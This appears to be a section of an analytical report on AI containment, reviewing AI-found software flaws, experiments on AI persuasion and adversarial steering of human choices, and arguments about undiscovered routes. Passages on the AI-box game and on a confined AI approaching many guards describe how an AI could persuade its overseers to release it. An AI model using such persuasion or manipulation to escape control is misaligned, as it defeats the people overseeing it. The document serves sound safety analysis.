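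In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and software developers access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model by telling it little more than to find a security flaw in a given program. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, it found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

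The flaw in FFmpeg shows how such mistakes go unnoticed. The program numbers the pieces of each video frame and uses one number to mean "no piece". Ordinary videos have a handful of pieces per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 of them, a real piece gets that number and the program treats empty space as part of the picture. Testers had run FFmpeg on millions of random files without coming across such a frame.

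AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) similarly claims that the company's AI system discovered all twelve flaws announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL's developers had to accept the flaws as real before announcing them.

The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives much larger totals for open-source software, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

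| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, after reproducing each problem themselves. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November because many reported findings were duplicates. It regards the number of fixes as a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

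Memory errors are the easiest to confirm, because a standard tool detects when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. Logic bugs have no comparable test. An earlier Claude model reported 112 memory errors in the web browser Firefox, and all of them were real. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also fixed 271 flaws that it found while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

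Reviewers disagree more about how serious the flaws are. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude to 89 per cent of 198 flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Of five reports about the file-transfer program curl, one described a security flaw, one described an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably a better measure of the danger, although maintainers may also have some reason to play it down.

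Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while almost none of the flaws had a fix. It also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws, which answers part of the first complaint. Neither complaint casts much doubt on the claim that the software contained flaws nobody had listed, because hundreds of fixes are good evidence for it.

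AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test therefore measures how well a model can combine known steps to attack a weak network, not how many undiscovered flaws remain in old code.

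### New kinds and new instances

Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public records from CVE, the standard catalogue of security flaws, and gives the kind of flaw in each. Sixty-five involve reading or writing outside the proper area of memory, or using memory after the program has released it. Attackers have exploited such errors since at least 1988, when the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet. Nearly all the others also belong to familiar kinds, such as missing checks on who may do what. One record is labelled "other", but its title describes a memory error.

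The public records therefore contain many new flaws but no obvious new kind of flaw. This is only weak evidence that the models cannot find new kinds, because the 95 records are a small part of the total and a new kind of flaw might receive the nearest existing label. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. They conclude that Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, although the particular flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either.

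By contrast, Rowhammer and Spectre were new kinds of flaw, and human researchers found both. Another memory error in FFmpeg doesn't make other programs less safe, but each of these flaws broke an assumption that programmers everywhere had relied on, so even code without mistakes could become unsafe.

The distinction also affects what people can foresee. Nobody could have listed the thousands of individual flaws in advance, which supports the enumeration claim. But programmers predicted decades ago that large C programs would contain memory errors, and they can usually understand and fix a particular error once they see it. These surprises are therefore more like an overlooked chess move than like the air conditioner.

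Defenders can also block a known kind of flaw without finding each instance. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, prevent most memory errors automatically, but they make exceptions for code that has to handle memory directly, such as code that controls hardware. Mythos Preview found a memory error in such code, in a program written in a memory-safe language to isolate a cloud service's customers from one another.

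## Human psychology: unknown rules that change when used

Nobody designed the human mind, and nobody can replace it with a safer version the way programmers can switch to a safer programming language. Arbital classes human psychology as a rich domain, and Yudkowsky's prediction that people would lose to "magic" is about contests over human minds.

His argument has three premises:

- The mind is very complicated, so people cannot search all the ways of influencing it.
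- Many pathways lead from what a person sees or reads to what they believe or do, and nobody has mapped most of them.
- The exploits that people have already found, such as optical illusions and hypnosis, were often surprising.

He concludes that we should expect more exploits.

The mind's complexity is good support for the enumeration claim, since nobody can list every sentence that might change someone's mind. Its unmapped pathways probably also produce effects nobody has listed, though many may be useless to an agent. For example, the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion make one of two equal lines look longer to most people, but seeing the illusion doesn't make them reveal a password.

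Two of the conditions for discovery are easier to meet in psychology than in physics or biology. An agent can act on a person's mind just by sending them text, and the internet holds an enormous record of how people respond to text.

### How people respond to exploitation

Regularities in human behaviour are less dependable than the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature, which stays the same however many refrigerators people build. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that regularities in behaviour can break down when governments try to use them. In earlier decades, for example, higher inflation had tended to go with lower unemployment. When governments accepted more inflation to get more jobs, workers came to expect it and asked for higher wages, and the gain in jobs faded.

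Advertisers have had a similar experience. In 1994, one of the first banner advertisements on the web reportedly drew clicks from 44 per cent of the people who saw it. The usual rate is now well below 1 per cent.

People also warn each other, and a warning about one fake invoice may make someone suspicious of a different one. By contrast, a fix for one software flaw usually leaves the others in place.

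But some rules change very little. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, although that person can trust the ruler. Old tricks also keep working on people who haven't heard of them. In the 19th century, swindlers wrote to strangers claiming to represent a rich prisoner in Spain, and promised a share of his fortune in return for money to free him. Emails with much the same plot still work today. An agent that approaches each person once, in private, may get what it wants before any warning spreads.

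### A program that steers choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices in simple games. They first trained a small neural network on records of people playing each game normally, to predict the players' next choices. They then used trial and error to train a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network instead of real people, because training it on people would have taken far too long. They tested the trained adversary on new volunteers.

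| Game | People whose choices trained the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the adversary's target 70 per cent of the time |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

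In the game with two squares, the player chooses a square 100 times and sometimes finds a reward. The adversary decides before each choice which squares hold one. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't put more on its target. It places the target's rewards when the player is likely to choose the target, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player is unlikely to look there. For example, some players tend to return to the target after finding nothing on the other square, so the adversary puts a reward on the other square for the next choice.

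In the key-pressing game, the adversary controls only the order of the shapes. Players should not press the key when a rare shape appears. The adversary places more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players make more mistakes, but still spreads them out because a cluster would keep players alert.

The investment game lasts ten rounds. The player receives 20 units each round and sends some to the adversary. The experimenters triple that amount, and the adversary decides how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another, trained to make the player's and adversary's total earnings equal, reduced the gap between them in a test on 155 people. If a player sends 10 units, the adversary receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves each of them with 20.

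The adversary needed behavioural data but no theory of how the mind works. It was a small program that could only play these games, which fits Yudkowsky's point that surprise does not require superior intelligence.

People can understand the tactics afterwards, and some of the tactics are old. Confidence tricksters build trust before they exploit it, and psychologists have known since the 1930s that occasional rewards can sustain a habit.

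The adversary did better against its model of people, which chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, than against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the volunteers whose play trained the model may have differed from those who faced the adversary. More generally, a model trained on normal play may be less accurate in the unusual situations an adversary creates. They think retraining the model on data from those situations would often fix this.

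The tactics also depended on how the player learned. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target option about 73 per cent of the time, but only 58.1 per cent against the model of human players. If people changed how they responded to rewards, an adversary trained on their earlier behaviour would probably lose much of its influence. These volunteers had little reason to change in a short game played for a few cents.

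### Small changes to a picture

Neural networks that recognise images have a weakness that people seem not to share. Very slight changes to many pixels can make a network label a picture of an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant. A program finds these changes by calculating how altering each pixel would affect the network's answer, and it keeps every alteration below a fixed limit.

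In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes also affect people. They first showed altered pictures very briefly to 38 people, who made more mistakes than when the same changes were turned upside down. But these changes were fairly large and might simply have hidden important details.

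Three larger experiments, with about 390 people in each, used smaller changes and had no time limit. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. One version had changes that made networks more likely to label it "cat", and the other had changes that made a different label more likely. Depending on the experiment, people chose the version that the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

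The bias was present even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. In the omelette experiment, with changes this small, people agreed with the networks 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A network that was not used to create the changes agreed 85.3 per cent of the time.

This is a better example of an unlisted route than the game-playing adversary. A psychologist asked to list ways of influencing a viewer would probably not have included what looks like faint noise. The program also needed no records of human behaviour, because networks trained on ordinary photographs had learned patterns that people are also slightly sensitive to.

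But the effect is tiny, and the question gave people almost no other basis for their answers. Even with the largest changes in these three experiments, people made few mistakes when asked to name what a single picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might make a photograph of a politician look slightly more like a cat, but say it is unknown whether such changes could make the politician look more trustworthy. A small bias might still matter if it affected millions of people.

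Earlier experiments had used more obvious changes and entirely artificial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested whether people agree with networks only because of the answers they can choose from. A network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, so people had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which might contain such a curve. Veerabadran and colleagues summarise the critics as concluding that the agreement is weak and depends on the images and the experimental design. In their own omelette experiment, people answered differently about the same two pictures when the question changed, so they were not just choosing the odder picture.

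### What makes AI persuasive

Persuasion by conversation is closer to the contest Yudkowsky has in mind. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons to expect AI systems to be good at it: they can write many replies and choose the best, they don't tire, and they have no reputation to protect.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested some of these advantages and several others. In their experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement, in points, between these people and others who had no persuasive conversation.

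The researchers gave the models eight instructions. The basic one, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an average effect of 8.3 points, while an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques based on psychological research did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging experiences.

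Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the popular fear that an AI system will persuade people mainly by finding each person's private weakness.

The models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, the proportion of its claims that checkers rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But falsehood itself did not seem to aid persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts made its claims less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

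### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of the same researchers, compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people talked to a human persuader or an AI system without being told which. Three of the experiments measured political opinions.

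| Persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Researchers then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters then made 54 per cent more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

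The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than that same comparison group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

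Most of the effect on opinions was gone when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to detect reliably. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### More of a known method

The AI's advantage might come from unlisted routes or from faster use of a known one. In a typical reply, the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' reply length and speed. With this version, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

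The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a group was. This suggests that the AI persuaded people by the familiar method of giving them many reasons, which it can do far faster than anyone can type.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a 54 per cent increase, so their new total was between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but did no better than the coached debaters. They may have used each claim more effectively, or had some other strength that counting claims doesn't measure.

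These experiments were also not designed to find unlisted routes. In the three on political opinions, the researchers told the AI to supply information because earlier work had found that method effective. An AI free to try anything over millions of conversations might find another method.

The 2025 experiments came closest to testing that possibility. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. They then had other models write at least 12 possible replies each time and used the one predicted to change opinions most. They did not specify what kind of reply the predictor should favor. With openly available models, this selection added 2.3 points, and the chosen replies contained more factual claims. Even a fairly open search therefore seems to have led partly back to the known method of using factual claims, although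 each set of replies followed a single instruction, which limited how different they could be.

The debaters could read everything the AI wrote and understand why it worked, so their loss is not an example of strong uncontainability. They lost because they could not write five times as much in a hundredth of the time. A stronger agent can therefore beat people at persuasion without knowing anything about the mind that people don't.

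### How well anyone can predict people

Some evidence points to limits on what anyone can learn about people from data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues used a study of about 4,200 American families with children born around 2000. They gave 160 teams of researchers almost 13,000 pieces of information about these families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams were asked to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

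Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that even the best predictions were poor. They scored predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that these scores are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. Only 6 per cent of the families used to train the models had been evicted, so predicting that nobody would be evicted would be correct about 94 per cent of the time without showing who was at risk.

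Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. One reason is that a great deal can happen between the ages of nine and fifteen. A parent may fall ill or a child may meet an unusually good teacher, and no analysis of the earlier data can predict such an event if nothing in the data pointed to it. Better data might help with other difficulties, such as circumstances the surveys never asked about.

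Predictions of choices in a laboratory are better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. When tested on people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur did better in all but one experiment than the models psychologists had written for particular experiments. Its average score corresponds to giving a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

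Centaur could also predict people's choices after some changes to the experiments, such as when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a treasure-hunting game from its training data.

Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model can therefore predict ordinary choices accurately but produce those predictions in a very unhuman way. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory, but it matters less to an agent that wants to influence people, which only needs a model that accurately predicts the choices it is trying to change. Dezfouli and colleagues influenced people's choices using a far smaller network than Centaur.

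### Steering a choice without predicting a life

A canvasser may be able to get a donation from a stranger today without being able to predict where that stranger will live in six years. The canvasser chooses what to say, watches the response and adjusts, and needs to influence only one decision a few minutes away. Someone predicting a child's life cannot control what happens and must allow for years of other influences, some of which may be chaotic.

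Steering a crowd also requires very little knowledge of any one member. Suppose a better message raises each person's chance of donating from 50 to 60 per cent. Someone predicting what each person would do after reading it could be right only 60 per cent of the time. But a fundraiser who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 100 more donors, and luck will rarely change that gain by more than about 45.

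It is much harder to make one particular person do something they have resolved not to do. A confined AI system would have to do this to get its guard to release it. An average shift of 13 points on political questions, among paid volunteers who had no reason to resist, is weak evidence of how the guard would behave.

Yudkowsky tried a version of this, starting in 2002. He played the confined system in typed conversations with people who had said nothing could persuade them to let it out. By his account, he won three of five games. He has never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the players. The players also knew no real AI would escape.

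An agent is more likely to persuade someone if it can approach many people. Suppose each of 100 guards has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving in. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agent must approach them one at a time, and the twentieth guard reports the attempt, after which everyone refuses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The guards therefore need a quick way to warn each other, even if they never learn which argument might have worked on the other eighty.

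## Arguing from past surprises to undiscovered routes

A guard who has never heard a convincing argument for opening the door has no direct evidence that one exists. But people have often overlooked routes that worked, so he can infer that they are probably overlooking some now. This inductive argument is the most general support for the claim that undiscovered routes exist, because it doesn't depend on the details of any one domain.

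### The 10th century and the 20th

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the best-known version of the argument. People in the 10th century could not have listed the strategies people would use in the 20th, or set limits on what they could do, even though both had the same kind of brain. By this reasoning, we should doubt that we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

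The argument is that if people with equal brains could differ this much, a far better mind should surprise us even more. But the equality of the brains also counts against the argument, because if the people of the 20th century were no more intelligent by nature, their advantage must have come from a thousand years of recorded experiments, better instruments and a much larger population. An AI system that starts work today begins with the 21st century's knowledge, as we do, so in that respect it is more like an exceptionally able person of our own time than a visitor from the 30th century.

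In about 984 the mathematician Ibn Sahl, who worked in Baghdad, described the law that determines how far light bends when it enters glass. He used it to design lenses that would start fires by focusing sunlight. European scholars did not find the law until the 17th century. But Ibn Sahl did not build a telescope. A person can find a rule that nobody else knows and still be far from most of the routes it makes possible.

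A defender of the argument can reply that many fast copies of an AI system could do a thousand years of thinking in a short time. That would reproduce part of the 20th century's advantage. The rest came from experiments, and faster thinking shortens only some of those.

People in later centuries also learned that some things were impossible. In the 12th century the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel, partly filled with mercury, that was supposed to turn forever. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from lead with furnaces and acids. Someone in the 10th century who refused to rule anything out would have allowed for both, but people in the 20th century had good reason to reject them. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who expects predictions to become less reliable in a world dominated by AI but thinks people could still use the laws of physics to exclude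 some possibilities.

If people can complete a search, some generation has to be the first to complete it, though the question about being the first generation seems to imply that we have no reason to think we are. Someone in 1800 could have argued correctly from the record of past exploration that an unknown continent remained, because nobody had yet seen Antarctica. The same argument would be wrong today, because satellites have photographed the whole surface of the Earth. The record of past discoveries therefore does not show how much territory is left. Carroll's argument about everyday matter relies instead on how thoroughly experiments have covered a range of energies, so it does not require us to know the final laws.

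### Theories nobody had thought of

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar induction. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed successful theories that had turned out to be false, and concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence of its truth. In 2006 Kyle Stanford raised the problem of unconceived alternatives, which concerns scientists rather than their theories. Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating all the rivals they can think of. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly missed a rival that the evidence supported just as well, and that today's scientists are probably doing the same.

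In the 1890s, for example, the biologist August Weismann argued that cells specialise because each division shares out the hereditary material, so that a muscle cell ends up with only the part that makes muscle. In fact, nearly every cell keeps all the material and uses only some of it, a possibility that did not occur to him.

Stanford's argument is more relevant to unlisted routes than Laudan's because it concerns what people fail to imagine. Anjan Chakravartty called it a "red herring", on the grounds that a good reply to Laudan would also answer Stanford. Magnus (2009) disagrees in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, arguing that unconceived alternatives help to explain why science sometimes falls short.

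One reply to Stanford is that scientists now search much more widely than they used to. If the amount of research doubles every twenty years, half of all the research ever done dates from the past twenty years, and seven-eighths from the past sixty. Ludwig Fahrbach has argued along these lines that most overturned theories date from a time when only a small part of the research done to date existed. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review favour ideas that other scientists already find plausible, so having more scientists may not produce a wider range of theories.

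Another reply is that many old results still hold even though the theories behind them have been replaced. Engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges, and Carnot's limit on engines still holds although physicists no longer believe that heat is a fluid. A new theory has to match the old one's predictions wherever tests have confirmed them.

A new theory that makes the same predictions as the old one in familiar conditions gives an inventor nothing new to use in those conditions. Einstein's theories, for example, did not show anyone how to float off the ground. They do matter for satellite navigation, where the clocks would drift by about 38 microseconds a day without a correction for relativity, but nobody in Newton's time could have measured such a small difference. Stanford's induction therefore supports the existence of undiscovered routes less strongly than that of undiscovered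 theories. It is most relevant in fields such as biology and psychology, where people have tested only a small part of what can happen.

### Reasoning about one's own unawareness

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, formalize the argument from past surprises for any decision maker. They model a game in which each player knows of only some of the possible sequences of moves. A player believes whatever is true in every sequence she considers possible. They prove that she can never believe that there is something she is unaware of, because she cannot notice anything missing from her own picture of the game.

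They therefore add induction to the model. By their definition, experience supports a statement if a player believes it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe it was ever false. Suppose the buyer of a firm has just learned that it may face a lawsuit. She now believes that "there is something I am unaware of" was true of her yesterday, and she doesn't believe it was ever false, so experience supports it today. She can also learn from other people. If she sees that the seller has overlooked something, she has reason to think that she has too.

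The conclusion is sensible, but the definition makes it too easy to reach. In the model, a player can never learn that "there is something I am unaware of" is false, so one past surprise supports the statement no matter how long the player goes without another. Because no experience can weaken this induction, it doesn't indicate how many surprises remain.

Grant and Quiggin also suggest when a player can stop worrying about surprises. Suppose in the past she noticed every unforeseen possibility at least five moves before it affected her. If the present game will end within five moves, she can reasonably assume she has thought of everything relevant. More generally, she can treat the rest of the game as a small world, in Savage's sense, if it is simple enough. Grant and Quiggin accept that this rule cannot prevent every surprise. They also note that one player may handle more complexity than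 another, so the same situation may be a small world for a stronger agent but not for the people watching it.

### Things people might never imagine

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) distinguishes what people cannot imagine yet from what they could never imagine. Refrigeration was in the first group for the 10th-century householder, because someone could have taught him how it works. Wolpert goes further and suggests that we may never be able to imagine some parts of reality.

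One of his arguments, which he admits is crude, uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something has been true in all *n* cases so far, the rule gives this probability that it will be true in the next case:

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

No member of any other species can understand all of human science, so Wolpert counts every other species as unable to grasp the whole of reality. If there have been a billion such species, the probability that humans are an exception is about one in a billion under the rule.

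Applying the rule assumes that humans are another case of the same sort. The same reasoning would imply that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, since none of the other billion species can. Also, the other species' failure to understand human science, which humans understand by definition, is no guide to how much of reality lies outside that science.

Wolpert has better evidence that more capable minds are possible. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed. The range of mental abilities across species has also grown over evolutionary history, and he sees no reason for it to stop growing with us. This evidence suggests that some future mind could do things we can't, but not that it would find a route to any particular goal.

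Wolpert also describes an endless hierarchy of imaginary computers. Each can call on an "oracle" that instantly answers questions that are very hard or impossible for the computers below it. However much people augment their minds, there will always be a higher level. But nobody knows how to build such oracles, and an AI system on an ordinary computer doesn't have one. He also suspects that human mathematics is limited because it consists entirely of finite strings of symbols, as human language does. Digital computers work with finite strings too, so if this is a limit, it also applies to them.

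### What a long failed search shows

People can also reason from the absence of surprises. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether a theory becomes more credible when scientists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, though they did not commit to any one version of it. Experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012.

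The argument has two steps. A failed search makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely it is that scientists already have a theory that will fit future observations. Dawid and colleagues prove that the failure raises the theory's probability if these conditions hold:

- The failure matters only as evidence about the number of alternatives.
- The number of alternatives does not depend on how hard the problem is.
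- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the accepted theory more likely to succeed.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that might be correct, the larger number makes both a failed search and the theory's success less likely.

In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem and singles out the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity.

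The same reasoning can apply to a list of routes, with "the list is complete" in place of "the theory will succeed". It cannot persuade anyone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. Yampolskiy, for instance, writes that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world. Whether the number is infinite depends on how one counts. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in the value of some number as a single theory, and two burglaries that differ only in timing, by one second, are likewise the same route for most purposes.

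A search may also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it, as Dawid and colleagues acknowledge. In an example with invented figures, the chance that an unlisted route exists is 0.5 before a team starts looking, and any such route is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. The team would miss an easy route 10 per cent of the time and a hard one 90 per cent of the time.

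| Situation | Probability before the search | Chance that the search fails | Probability after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlisted route | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| An easy route exists | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| A hard route exists | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The failed search raises the probability that the list is complete from 0.50 to 0.67. But if an undiscovered route exists, it is almost certainly hard to find.

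Our own failure to find a route is much better evidence about agents like us than about agents that can solve problems we find hard. Before the first team's search, an equally able second team had a 25 per cent chance of finding a route. After the first team fails, that chance falls to 6 per cent. For a stronger agent that always finds easy routes and finds hard ones 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls only from 45 to 27 per cent. An AI model, for example, found the OpenBSD flaw that experts had missed for 27 years.

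Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem achieves. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without direct observations. Tushar Menon argues that a failed search for alternatives provides significant support only if one starts with implausible probabilities for how many exist. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research.

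Starting probabilities also matter for undiscovered routes. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing them on the record of similar theories, and one could likewise use the record of similar lists to estimate whether a list of routes is complete. Lists of the flaws in a large program have nearly always proved incomplete, so anyone who claims to have found every flaw should expect to be wrong. Lists of the forces that affect everyday objects have a much better recent record.

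### Estimating the chance of something new

Sometimes a record of past finds is detailed enough to yield a number. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who were breaking the German navy's Enigma codes during the Second World War, worked out how to estimate the probability of something that had never happened before. The Good–Turing estimate is:

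chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of finds

Suppose a naturalist has trapped 200 beetles, and 12 of the species appear only once. The chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6 per cent. If the beetles arrived in a random order, each of the 200 was equally likely to be the last one she caught. The last beetle was new to her only if no other beetle in the collection belonged to its species, and this is true of 12 of the 200. The last catch therefore had a 6 per cent chance of being new, and the next catch should have much the same chance.

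The estimate does not show how many species remain unseen or whether any of them bite. The unseen 6 per cent might be 12 species that each make up half a per cent of the beetles, or 600 that each make up a hundredth of a per cent.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied methods of this kind to software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. If it finds no flaws for a week, its user will want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal one. Böhme treats pieces of code as species and each test as a sample. The residual risk is then no greater than the chance that the next test will reach code that no earlier test has reached.

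However, one test can run many pieces of code, which distorts the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* where the first test runs 23 pieces of code. Each has appeared once in one test, so the estimate is 23, but a probability cannot exceed 1. On the hundredth test, the program enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21.

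Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other test. Three of the first hundred do, which gives an estimate of 3 per cent. Ma and Chao had developed this method with a form of Chinese poem in mind, because characters that occur only once often appear together in the same line. In trials on eight real programs, its typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. A tester who used the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time.

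These methods assume that each new sample comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same probabilities. That is reasonable for a fuzzer that always generates inputs in the same way. But the widely used greybox fuzzers adapt their inputs to the results of earlier ones, so their chance of finding a given flaw changes as they run. According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, nobody can estimate the residual risk of such a search directly, though the chance of reaching new code still gives an upper limit.

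A stronger agent may search in an entirely different way from past searchers. The naturalist's traps catch beetles that walk along the ground, so her 6 per cent does not apply to a colleague who shines a lamp into the treetops. Similarly, a program might fail only when a 32-bit number in its input has one particular value. Ten million random tests have about a 0.23 per cent chance of hitting that value. If all the tests run the same familiar code, the Good–Turing estimate will be zero. Someone who reads the program can work out the value and trigger the flaw on the first attempt.

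The Good–Turing estimate is still useful against opponents who resemble past ones. A bank with good records of fraud could use it to estimate how often ordinary criminals will try something new, but should not use the same figure for an agent that can read all its software.

### One chance in three

Without a suitable record, people have to choose a probability by judgement. Arbital does this when it estimates at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence would be uncontainable if it had more options than the proof oracle. Arbital gives a number only because "almost all" and "might be" are too vague for practical use.

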